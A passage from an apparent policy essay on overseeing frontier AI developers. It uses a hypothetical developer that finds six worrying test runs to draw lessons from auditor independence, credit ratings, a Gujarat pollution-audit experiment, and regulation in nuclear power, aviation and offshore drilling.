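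The developer could try to capture the group instead. Ayres and Braithwaite's solution is to let other groups compete for the role, so that a group can lose its place if it becomes too friendly with the developer. This requires several groups with enough expertise to understand the evidence and enough money to operate without industry funding. In ten of Wei and colleagues' interviews, experts mentioned the industry's influence on academic research, including through funding and access to computing power. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for AI research and policy work, and more access to policymakers for civil society groups.

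The greater drawback of including a campaigning group is that the developer may be less candid. It may tell an official about the 6 runs in the week it finds them because it expects a quiet conversation about how serious they are. If the group is in the room, the developer may wait until it has a better explanation, or say nothing. The legitimate need for some secrecy is another reason to limit who attends.

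An overseer could give the group a smaller role than Ayres and Braithwaite propose, for example by letting a few members read the full file in confidence six months after each launch. The official would then know that outsiders were going to see how the 6 runs were handled, and the developer could still raise a problem early without facing a public campaign the next day. But the group would see the file too late to stop a dangerous launch, so for the most capable models it would need to see it beforehand, even if that made the developer somewhat less candid.

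## Can an auditor stay honest when the audited company pays it?

The state pays a government official's salary, even one who may hope for a job at a developer, but a private auditor usually gets its fee from the company it examines. Suppose the developer with the 6 bad runs hires an auditor, which finds the runs in the logs. The developer's managers call the test artificial, ask the auditor to leave the runs out of its public report, and mention that next year's contract is coming up. The auditor needs this client to renew, but it also needs the public to believe its reports, because most clients are paying for an audit the public will believe.

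### What the auditor stands to lose

Let *F* be the present value of the profit the auditor expects from this client in future, and *T* the value of the profit it expects from all its clients, including this one. If it reports the runs, it loses the client with probability *a*. If it leaves them out, someone discovers the omission with probability *p*, and in the simplest case every client then leaves. Honesty pays at least as well as concealment if

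*pT* ≥ *aF*.

For the auditor to stay honest, its expected loss of reputation must be at least as large as its expected loss of this client's future fees. So the client's share of the auditor's future profits, *F*/*T*, can't exceed *p*/*a*. With *p* = 0.2 and *a* = 0.5, the limit is 40 percent. If both losses would start at the same time, the discount factor δ drops out, because a more patient auditor cares more about both its reputation and keeping the contract.

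DeAngelo (1981) argued in *Auditor size and audit quality* that large audit firms are more independent for this reason. The table compares two auditors, each with total future profits worth 100, using the same *p* and *a*.

| Auditor | Future profit from the client with the fault | Expected loss from reporting it | Expected loss from hiding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 small clients | 1 | 0.5 | 20 |
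| One dominant client and 40 small ones | 60 | 30 | 20 |

The auditor with 100 clients would be foolish to lie for one of them. The other does better by lying for its dominant client.

Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, explain where *F* comes from in DeAngelo's theory. Auditing a company gets cheaper once the auditor knows its books, so firms bid less for new clients than the first audit costs them and recover the money later, unless they lose the client early. An auditor's profits from its other clients act as a "collateral bond" that it forfeits if those clients learn it has cheated. Simunic and Stein object that nobody had shown that audit costs fall much with experience. They also find the link between an auditor's size and its ability to discover problems vague, although DeAngelo counts discovery as part of audit quality.

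The bond also works only if the other clients would leave a discredited auditor. A company that wants investors to trust its accounts would leave, but one that only needs the signature required by law might prefer an auditor known to be lenient.

A large firm's local office may depend heavily on a client that hardly matters to the firm as a whole. *Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) covers 6,747 American companies and the 499 local offices of the largest accounting firms that audited them. No client made up more than 0.2 percent of a firm's audited sales nationwide, but the average client made up about 8 percent of its local office's. Among 2,439 companies in possible financial trouble, the offices were more likely to warn that their larger clients might fail. They also allowed larger clients less freedom to adjust their reported earnings. Reynolds and Francis concluded that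 auditors feared the lawsuits and bad publicity that would follow a mistake about a large company.

### Arthur Andersen and the reforms that followed

In September 2000, Francis sent these results to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, which was considering whether to stop auditors from selling consulting to the companies they audited. He told the SEC he had found no evidence that dependence on large clients made auditors lenient. In December 2001, the energy company Enron went bankrupt after Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, had approved its misleading accounts for years.

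Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, just over half of it for non-audit work. That was about 0.6 percent of Andersen's roughly $9 billion in worldwide revenue. If Enron's share of Andersen's profits was similar, a 0.6 percent chance of discovery should have kept the firm honest, even if honesty was certain to lose it the client. But Enron was the largest client of the Houston office, whose partners had built their careers on it. In February 2001, senior partners discussed whether to keep Enron, noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and kept it. An in-house accounting expert had objected to some of Enron's methods, and in March, after Enron complained, Andersen removed the expert from any role in the audit.

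Andersen lost almost everything after its staff shredded Enron documents in the autumn of 2001. Prosecutors charged the firm in March 2002, and many clients left before a jury convicted it in June. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Andersen had once employed about 85,000 people, most of whom had never worked on Enron. The partners who had worked on Enron might have expected a much milder penalty, because in June 2001 Andersen had settled a case over its audits of Waste Management for $7 million and stayed in business. The collapse shows that a reputation worth billions to a firm may not restrain the few people who make a particular decision, though one case doesn't refute Reynolds and Francis's averages.

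Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit body under the SEC that registers auditors, inspects their work (every year for the largest firms) and can fine or ban them. The act also barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to their audit clients. The audited company still pays the auditor, but the act moved the choice of auditor from the company's managers to a committee of independent directors.

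Inspections raise *p*, and publishing their results can also give careful auditors an advantage. Christensen et al. (2016) found that investors treat the number of faults the board finds as a sign of an audit firm's overall quality. In a doctoral thesis, Erinc reports work with Angela Pettinicchio showing that companies are more likely to choose auditors that do well in the board's inspections.

The board has also had trouble with employees moving to the firms it inspects. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG, another of the largest firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. A former board employee brought some of them when KPMG hired him, and one still working at the board, who wanted a job at KPMG, leaked more. KPMG reviewed the listed audits before the inspectors arrived, and in 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty.

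Three former SEC chairmen urged Congress to make companies change audit firms regularly. Congress only required audit firms to change the partner in charge every five years. The board reopened the question in 2011 but dropped it after the House of Representatives voted to forbid such a rule. The European Union has required listed companies to change audit firms since 2016, normally after ten years.

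The evidence on rotation is mixed. In an American study from 2004, Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy found that fraudulent reporting was more likely in an auditor's first three years with a client than later, perhaps because new auditors know too little about the company, or because companies in trouble change auditors more often. Italy offers a better test, because its law long limited auditors to three terms of three years. Mara Cameran and colleagues found that auditors there were strictest in the final term, when they had no renewal to win. The auditor's condition predicts this, because *F* falls to zero as the end approaches. A shrinking horizon helps the public here because it is the auditor's relationship with the client that is ending.

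### Ratings that the issuer pays for

Credit rating agencies, which grade bonds by the risk that the borrower won't repay, once sold their ratings to investors. According to *Credit Rating Industry* (Jeon and Lovo, 2013), they began charging the companies issuing the bonds instead in the early 1970s, partly because photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their top grade, AAA, to about 60 percent of "structured" products, which bundle many loans together, but to fewer than 1 percent of company bonds. Moody's alone later downgraded more than 36,000 slices of structured products.

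Rating agencies had argued that they would never risk their reputations by inflating ratings. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) tested that argument in a model and found that it holds only if an agency earns enough of its income from something other than rating complex products.

In a simplified example, a rating agency earns 2 per period from rating simple bonds honestly. It also rates one complex product per period, and earns a fee of 1 only if it grades the product highly, because otherwise the issuer drops the product. Half of these products deserve the high grade. If the agency overrates a bad one, there is a 5 percent chance that investors find out and never trust it again. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, the agency's future honest business is worth 22.5, so a lie gains 1 but has an expected loss of about 1.1, and the agency stays honest. If the fee for a complex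 product rises to 3, its future honest business is worth 31.5, but a lie now gains 3 for an expected loss of only about 1.6, so the agency does better by lying.

In the full model, the agency may be either committed to honesty or strategic, as in Benabou and Laroque's work on financial gurus. A better reputation lets it charge more for a high rating. Once complex products provide most of its income and its reputation is good enough, a strategic agency inflates every rating it can. Mathis and his co-authors found that, other things equal, the share of subprime mortgage products with an AAA rating rose over the eight years they examined.

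Honest mistakes could explain part of that rise. Jeon and Lovo report that in 2007 one agency's model still assumed house prices would keep going up. But *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a study by Griffin and Tang that compared two teams inside the same agency. The team that monitored existing ratings judged structured products more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades.

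Clients can also get inflated ratings by shopping around. In a 2012 model by Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, issuers pay only for the ratings they like, and some investors take every rating at face value. Competition can then make ratings less useful, because an issuer has more agencies to choose from. Ratings inflation is worst in booms, when more investors are trusting and failures that could expose an agency are rare.

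*Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* shows that shopping for ratings misleads people even when every agency is honest, if issuers needn't reveal which agencies they approached. Suppose an AI system has a dangerous fault, and an honest auditor has an 80 percent chance of finding it. A developer that hires one auditor has a 20 percent chance of getting a clean report. If it secretly hires three auditors whose errors are independent and publishes only the best report, that chance rises to 49 percent.

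Jeon and Lovo describe evidence that structured products with a rating from only one agency were more likely to be downgraded later. But over 80 percent had two or three ratings, so ratings shopping wasn't universal. The evidence on competition is also mixed. Moody's and Standard & Poor's issued higher and less informative ratings when Fitch became a serious rival. But when Standard & Poor's began to rate insurers, it set stricter standards than the agency that had previously been the only one rating them.

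Regulation can weaken a rating agency's concern for its reputation. American rules long required some investors to hold highly rated bonds, so a high rating was valuable even if nobody believed it. The main agencies remained powerful after 2008 despite the damage to their reputations. Illinois will require AI audits from 2028, and a law like this could likewise create demand for certificates whether or not the audits are informative.

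Mathis and his co-authors propose that a trading platform, not the issuer, should pay the agency. But a platform that earns commission on sales has its own incentive to inflate sellers' ratings, as Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin (2025) show in *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard*. In 2010, Congress told the SEC to study a board that would assign agencies to structured products, but the SEC never set one up.

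### An experiment that changed who chose and paid the auditor

The Gujarat pollution regulator that took part in the experiment with random inspections also let Duflo and colleagues change how auditors worked. Since 1996, a court order had required the state's high-pollution plants to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator. The rules already barred an audit firm from working for the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify dishonest auditors. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that typically cost about 40,000 to do properly, which suggests many auditors skipped some measurements.

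The experiment covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. For 240 of them, nothing changed. The other 233 had to accept four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks, ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

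Towards the end, the researchers also re-checked some of the plants under the old system. The table is calculated from their estimates and covers all the pollutants they compared.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| False reports of compliance | 29% | 5% |

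Under the old system, the auditors' readings looked suspicious even without a re-check, because 73 percent of those for soot and dust fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. Only 19 percent of the re-checks fell in that range, and 59 percent were over the limit.

Plants under the new system also reduced their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 percent according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator rarely shut down plants just over the limit or threatened to, but it did so in more than 70 percent of cases where emissions were over ten times the limit, so an honest report put only the worst polluters at much risk of a shutdown.

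Each plant got either the whole package or none of it, so the experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and re-checks. But several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come only from recruiting better auditors. The extra income alone can't explain it either, because these firms had that money while auditing both groups of plants.

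There is weaker evidence about two of the parts, accuracy pay and re-checks. Reported pollution jumped in the new system when accuracy pay began, but every auditor in that system started receiving it at the same time, so there was no comparison group. Auditors who had recently been re-checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they thought re-checks might happen there too. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts need each other. An auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the numbers if there were no re-checks, and it would still profit from being known as lenient without random assignment.

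Gujarat introduced random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015. Four years later, the regulator still hadn't introduced on-site re-checks, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a review by 3ie, one of the experiment's funders. No official gave a reason, though 3ie suggests a lack of staff or money, or pressure from existing auditors. The experiment doesn't show whether the reform works without re-checks.

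### What a market for AI audits would need

An auditor of frontier AI developers can't spread its risk over a hundred clients, because there are only a handful of developers. If it has five equally valuable clients and would certainly lose any client it criticised, it has a financial reason to stay honest only if the chance of its dishonesty being discovered is at least 20 percent. With two clients, the chance must be at least 50 percent. A large accounting firm with thousands of other clients would depend less on any one developer, but its AI team might depend on that developer as much as Andersen's Houston partners did on Enron.

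A small market also makes it easier for an auditor to build a reputation for leniency. *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation* argues that a rating agency wants investors to think it is honest and issuers to think it is lenient, and that it is more likely to inflate ratings when a few issuers keep coming back. Frontier developers would notice how an auditor had treated them last time, while the public would see only the published report.

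The developer should therefore neither choose the auditor nor negotiate the fee. A public body could collect a levy from all developers and pay auditors a fixed price that covers a thorough audit. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where it takes time to learn a client's business, as it would in AI. But if only three organisations can do the work, each will expect to audit the same developer again. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people moving between developers and auditors, public disclosure of financial ties, and standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor. If developers still choose their auditors, they should have to name every auditor they approached.

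A second team would need to re-check some of the auditor's work. In Gujarat, such a team could return to the same chimney a few days later. An AI developer may have retrained its model by then, so it would have to keep the exact version the auditor tested, along with the logs. The second team could then repeat a random fifth of the tests and look for omitted results, like the 6 runs the auditor had left out.

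Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American accounting board, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. That threat is weak if hardly anyone could take the auditor's place. After Andersen's collapse left four large accounting firms, American prosecutors settled a criminal tax case against KPMG for $456 million in 2005, partly because they feared losing another firm. The AI body would therefore need smaller penalties too, such as banning the individuals who signed a false report. Even an honest auditor will change little unless the overseer acts on its reports. In Gujarat, only the plants that expected severe punishment cut their pollution.

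## What do nuclear power, aviation and offshore drilling show?

Regulators of reactors, aircraft and oil rigs have relied on companies' own reports for decades. After disasters, official inquiries have published much of what the companies knew and what they told their overseers. Cooperation has lasted in two of the five cases below, but it broke down in the other three. The same questions help explain each case: what someone could gain by hiding a fault, how likely anyone was to discover it, what each side would lose, which side depended on the other, and what kept the arrangement going or ended it.

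### Nuclear plants that inspect one another

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but the accident damaged the prospects of every company that ran a reactor. In December, those companies set up the non-profit Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes this self-regulation as a surprising success that transformed nuclear safety. As the title suggests, another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all the companies.

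Suppose careless maintenance at one plant raises the yearly chance of an accident by one in a thousand, and an accident would cost the owner $10 billion and each of 25 other companies $2 billion. The owner's expected loss is $10 million a year, which it might accept to save $15 million on maintenance. The other companies' combined expected loss is $50 million a year, so they have good reason to pay for inspectors and put pressure on the owner.

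The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, the presidential inquiry into the 2010 spill, studied INPO as a possible model for drilling companies. Its *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) describes how INPO inspected nuclear plants. Every two years, about 20 inspectors spent two weeks studying a plant's data and another two weeks on site. A third of them worked for INPO permanently, a third were on long loan from nuclear companies, and the rest came from other companies for that one visit, so the teams included people who were hard to mislead because they ran control rooms themselves.

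Once a year, INPO's president met the chief executives with no one else present and read out every plant's grade, from 1 (best) to 5. About 40 percent of plants got a 1, and between 10 and 15 percent got a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 would trigger a shutdown, but INPO hadn't given one since the late 1980s. A bad grade hurt a company's standing with its peers and also raised its insurance bill, because the industry's insurance company saw the grades and charged more for badly run plants. A company that left INPO risked losing that insurance.

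Some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and senior executives responded by giving it more authority, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington research institute. Its power still had limits. From December 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. INPO wrote to and met with the owner, Philadelphia Electric, for more than two years. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's plan for reopening, and several top executives lost their jobs. Peer pressure alone hadn't fixed the plant, but it worked much better once the NRC had closed it.

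The NRC kept its own inspectors. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's inspections in place of its own. In 1982 the NRC had cut one kind of special inspection from ten plants a year to between three and six, because INPO was doing similar work. But it was also carrying out about 6,000 regular inspections a year.

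INPO kept its reports confidential, arguing that companies would become defensive if the public could read about every failure to reach a standard of excellence. The NRC's inspectors at each plant had to read the reports, but they couldn't keep copies or base enforcement on them. This secrecy left the public less informed. Over two years, the NRC dropped about 12 of its own public warnings because INPO had already alerted the industry privately. The NRC still issued about 90 such warnings a year, but GAO recommended that it publish every warning.

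Public Citizen, a consumer group, compared 56 INPO documents with the NRC's assessments of the same plants. It concluded that the NRC had failed to address problems INPO had raised, according to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*. GAO's findings don't settle whether Public Citizen was right, because an inspector can read a warning without acting on it.

Neither INPO nor the NRC prevented a serious deception at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. In 2001, the NRC wanted plants of its type to check the reactor lid for cracks by the end of the year. The owner, FirstEnergy, persuaded the NRC to wait until February 2002, partly by making false statements about earlier inspections. In March 2002, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the lid, leaving only a steel lining about a centimetre thick to hold in the pressure. FirstEnergy later paid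 $28 million in a deal to avoid prosecution. The deception gained it about seven weeks of operation, close to the two months at stake for the developer with the 6 runs.

*Why NRC Nuclear Safety Inspections are Necessary*, by the campaign group Union of Concerned Scientists, argues that companies' self-assessments can't replace the NRC's engineering inspections. Davis-Besse supports that argument, but it also shows that a company can persuade a regulator to accept a delay even when the regulator has inspectors at the plant.

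### Why pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low their clearance from air traffic control allowed them to fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the TWA crew.

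In 1975, the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, began asking pilots to report near misses. Many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976. It removes names and other identifying details before sharing the lessons from a report.

The FAA promises not to use these reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation in another way, a pilot who filed a report within ten days still normally escapes a fine or suspension, as long as the violation was unintentional and the pilot has no other violation on record from the previous five years. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have filed more than two million reports.

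Immunity is worth most to a pilot who thinks a controller will probably report the mistake anyway. If nobody else could reveal the mistake, immunity is worth nothing, and the scheme has to rely on the pilot's concern for safety. Pilots have an unusually direct reason to care about safety because they are on board.

Immunity would help the developer with the 6 runs much less than it helps a pilot, because the developer would still face a two-month delay. A near miss is over by the time the pilot reports it, and the airline can usually fly the plane again the next day.

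The FAA also has a reason to keep its promise. If it used one of these reports to punish the pilot who filed it, other pilots would stop reporting their mistakes, and the FAA would lose a source of about 100,000 warnings a year. NASA's role makes the promise easier to keep, since the FAA doesn't receive the names.

Serious failures in aviation are usually discovered even if nobody confesses. Flight recorders survive most crashes, and an independent agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates and publishes its findings. The confidential reports add warnings of possible crashes. They can't show how common a mistake is, though, because a rise in reports may only mean that more people are filing them.

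### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees approve parts of aircraft designs on its behalf, because the manufacturers have far more engineers. It used to appoint and supervise these employees directly. From 2009, Boeing chose and managed its own. While Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, fewer than 50 FAA staff were overseeing about 1,500 of them.

Boeing wanted existing 737 pilots to switch to the MAX without expensive simulator training. It promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the FAA required that training. Boeing added software called MCAS to make the MAX handle like older models, and this software could push the plane's nose down in response to a single sensor.

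In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS switched on by mistake, and described the result as catastrophic. In 2020, a US House committee found that Boeing had not told the FAA about this result, although some of its employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS, Boeing's flight-control software, on two planes, and 346 people died in the crashes. Achim and Knoepfle note in their paper on scheduled inspections that the inquiry blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". They put Boeing's operating loss at more than $20 billion. If hiding the danger saved Boeing, say, $300 million in discounts to Southwest, it was financially worthwhile only if the chance of such a loss was below 1.5 percent.

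Boeing's managers may have believed it was. They assumed pilots would recognise the fault and react within about four seconds. They also had deadlines to meet long before any crash could expose a bad decision. In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf, 39 percent of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. A company with a lot to lose from a disaster can still fail to report a danger if the people who know about it expect to suffer for raising it.

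The FAA made its own mistakes even when it had better information. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months later.

In 2020, Congress gave the FAA more control over the choice of company employees who act on its behalf and allowed it to fine managers who interfere with their work. But in January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts, and Boeing had no record of who had removed the panel during assembly. The FAA's head admitted that the agency had been too hands-off. The agency put more inspectors in Boeing's factories and capped production of the MAX at 38 planes a month.

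The FAA later began to restore some of Boeing's freedom. In September 2025, it let Boeing certify some finished MAX planes as safe to fly, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors, which gave the FAA a regular chance to compare Boeing's work with its own. In October, it raised the production cap to 42 planes a month. The FAA had also shown Boeing that it could take the power to certify away, by issuing all the certificates for new MAX planes itself since 2019.

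Prosecutors had more trouble punishing Boeing. In 2021, the company agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, to settle a charge that it had deceived the FAA. The Justice Department concluded in 2024 that Boeing had broken that agreement, but in 2025 it dropped the prosecution in return for another settlement worth about $1.1 billion. Boeing is one of two companies that make most of the world's large airliners, and it is a major supplier to the American military, so the government may have been reluctant to risk ruining it, as prosecutors were with KPMG.

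### The agency that sold the drilling rights

Until 2010, the Minerals Management Service both sold companies the right to drill in American waters and regulated their safety. It was collecting about $13 billion a year for the government, so a safety rule that slowed drilling could also reduce that revenue. According to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*, the inquiry into Deepwater Horizon concluded that the agency had faced this conflict since its creation.

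The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill found that the agency's budget for leasing and regulation stayed flat or fell for twenty years while deepwater production boomed. The agency also depended on the industry's knowledge. Many of its safety rules came from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobbying group, which resisted rules that would have cost its members money.

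The Outer Continental Shelf Safety Oversight Board's *Report to Secretary of the Interior Ken Salazar* (2010), an internal government inquiry, found that applications to change drilling permits in the New Orleans district rose by 71 percent in four years. Companies would telephone one district office after another until an engineer gave them the answer they wanted. During the drilling ban that followed the Deepwater Horizon disaster, one office told a company to wait for an exemption, and the company then got approval from another. Inspectors had no standard training or certification. According to HuffPost's *Regulatory Capture Of Oil Drilling Agency Exposed In Report*, industry representatives routinely bullied inspectors, and managers often undercut them when they reported violations.

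The agency's inspections also became easier to prepare for. A 1990 National Academies report had rejected letting companies inspect themselves and recommended more unannounced visits. Yet the share of deepwater inspections that were unannounced fell from about one in nine in 2000 to one in 80 in 2009, according to an analysis of official inspection data reported in *Offshore safety inspections were compromised*, by the campaign group Oil Change International. At the 2009 rate, a rig inspected every month would get a surprise visit about once every seven years.

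Some inspectors had a personal reason to be lenient. According to Newser's *Feds Let Big Oil Fill Out Own Inspection Forms*, the department's inspector general found that between 2005 and 2007 inspectors accepted gifts from oil companies and let them fill in their own inspection reports. One inspected a drilling company's platforms four times while negotiating a job with the company.

The law didn't require companies to report near misses, so they had little to fear from keeping quiet about them. The agency had proposed collecting more data on incidents, but dropped the plan after the industry complained about the cost. The United States had the highest reported rate of deaths in offshore drilling among comparable countries, but the lowest rate of reported injuries. Deaths are hard to hide, so the inquiry suspected that companies were failing to report many injuries.

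On 20 April 2010, the well beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig blew out, killing 11 people and releasing about 4.9 million barrels of oil. Halliburton, which cemented the well, had mixed a cement that repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests. Federal rules contained no meaningful requirements for testing cement, so nobody had to tell the regulator about the failures. A company could have answered all the regulator's questions honestly without revealing the danger.

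The crew might not have spoken up either. In a survey on the rig a few weeks earlier, 46 percent of respondents thought some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe conditions.

The government abolished the agency less than two months after the blowout. It gave leasing to one new agency and safety to another, as the National Academies' *Modernizing the U.S. Offshore Oil and Gas Inspection Program* (2021) explains. The presidential inquiry called on drilling companies to create their own version of INPO, independent of the industry's lobbyists. Instead, the American Petroleum Institute, an industry lobby group, set up a safety centre in 2011. Five years later, the National Academies' *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* (2016) still urged the industry to create an independent body.

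### Tokyo Electric's falsified records

In 2000, an engineer who had inspected reactors for General Electric wrote to the Japanese government. He said that Tokyo Electric, Japan's largest power company, had concealed damage he found at its Fukushima Daiichi plant in 1989. Officials asked Tokyo Electric to investigate and revealed his name to the company. The public heard about the case only in August 2002, when the regulator announced that Tokyo Electric might have falsified inspection records in 29 cases, many of them involving cracks in reactor parts.

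The company had a lot to gain by hiding even harmless cracks. Japanese rules in effect required an old reactor to be as good as new, and until 2003 they included no standard for deciding which cracks were safe to leave alone. Reporting a crack could therefore mean a long and expensive shutdown, even if the company's engineers were sure it was harmless. The developer with the 6 runs is in a similar position, because some of its staff think the test was too artificial to mean much.

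Tokyo Electric's senior leaders resigned, and by April 2003 the company had shut down all 17 of its reactors for checks. But the punishment came more than ten years after some of the deceptions. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, a loss ten years away counts for about a third as much as a loss today, and for even less to a manager who expects to have retired by then.

The scandal didn't lead to full disclosure. In 2007, the company admitted about 200 cases of altered data between 1977 and 2002, and that it had hidden an accidental nuclear chain reaction in a Fukushima Daiichi reactor during maintenance in 1978. In 2008, its engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant, where the reactors stood on ground 10 metres above sea level. The company gave this estimate to the regulator on 7 March 2011. Four days later, a tsunami of about that height flooded the plant,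 and three reactors melted down.

In 2012, an inquiry appointed by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" and blamed collusion between the government, regulators and Tokyo Electric. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and it relied on the companies' expertise. In the early 1990s, another government safety body had considered making plants prepare for a long loss of all electric power, which is what caused the meltdowns after the tsunami. It asked the companies to draft the reasons for not requiring this.

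The overseer let the companies write its excuse for not regulating them, which is stronger evidence of capture than bank supervisors' lenient ratings. The documents don't show that anyone took a bribe. Officials may simply have shared the industry's belief that such an accident wouldn't happen in Japan.

In 2012, Japan replaced its nuclear regulator with an independent authority, which made companies meet new safety standards before they could restart their reactors. Tokyo Electric didn't restart one until January 2026.

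### What separates the cases

| Case | Gain from hiding a fault | Who could discover it | Overseer's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear companies and INPO | Avoiding repairs and shutdowns | Inspectors from other companies and the NRC | Other companies would also suffer from an accident |
| Pilots and NASA | Avoiding fines and suspensions | Controllers and crash investigators | NASA can't punish pilots |
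| Boeing and the FAA | Cheaper pilot training and a faster launch | Mostly Boeing's own employees | Depended on Boeing's engineers |
| Drilling companies and the Minerals Management Service | Time and money | Few inspectors and few surprise visits | Raised revenue from drilling |
| Tokyo Electric and its regulator | Avoiding shutdowns over cracks | Employees and contractors | Belonged to a ministry that promoted nuclear power |

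In the two arrangements that lasted, people outside the company or cockpit had a good chance of discovering a serious fault, and the overseer had little to gain by ignoring it. In the three that failed, insiders knew most of the important facts, and the overseer needed the industry's expertise, revenue or goodwill. The length of the relationship doesn't explain the failures. Boeing and the FAA had worked together for half a century and expected to continue, and Tokyo Electric could hardly have replaced its regulator.

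Companies don't always police one another, even when a disaster at one of them hurts them all. After Deepwater Horizon, the US government stopped deepwater drilling by all companies, including those not involved in the accident, yet the industry didn't create an independent inspector. Chemical companies started a voluntary safety programme called Responsible Care after a leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill cites research that attributes the programme's success to peer pressure. But in 2000, the economists Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that American members had been improving their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. At that time the programme had no outside inspections and had not expelled any member for poor performance. Nuclear companies, by contrast, faced inspectors, an insurer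 and a regulator that could shut them down.

These comparisons are much weaker evidence than the experiments with pollution auditors in Gujarat. All five cases are well known because of how they turned out. Many lenient regulators never have a disaster, and nobody holds an inquiry into them. Judgements of success can also change. In January 2011, the presidential inquiry into Deepwater Horizon described the FAA's use of Boeing's engineers as a good example of sharing expertise. If the lid at Davis-Besse had given way in 2002, INPO might now be an example of failure.

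Outsiders also know less about the successes. INPO keeps its grades secret, so much of the evidence that it works comes from the industry. Plants had far fewer unplanned shutdowns after 1979, but nobody can say how much of that improvement would have happened without INPO. The NRC also tightened its rules, companies trained operators better, and in the 1990s competition in some electricity markets gave owners another reason to keep reactors running.

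Offshore drilling is a slightly better comparison. Between 2004 and 2009, workers in American waters died at more than four times the rate, per hour worked, of those in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. Britain and Norway made companies show how they would control the risks of each installation, while American regulators relied mainly on detailed rules. The gap suggests that oversight matters, but the workforces, contractors and equipment may have differed too.

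### How far AI resembles these industries

Frontier AI developers also share the risk of a scandal. If one hides a dangerous result and a serious accident follows, legislators may restrict them all, so careful developers have a reason to support inspections of careless ones. AI expertise is concentrated in the companies, as nuclear expertise was. INPO dealt with this by borrowing specialists and paying its own staff as much as the industry did. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, just under $1 million per reactor, which the companies could easily afford.

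But most nuclear companies had a local monopoly and seldom competed for customers, so they could show their methods to an inspector from another company without much risk. AI developers compete fiercely, and a visiting engineer from a rival might learn something worth billions of dollars. When the inquiry suggested an INPO for drilling, oil executives also worried about trade secrets, and about whether cooperation could break competition law. An AI version would probably need permanent inspectors who can't join a rival for some time after leaving, instead of engineers on short loan from other developers.

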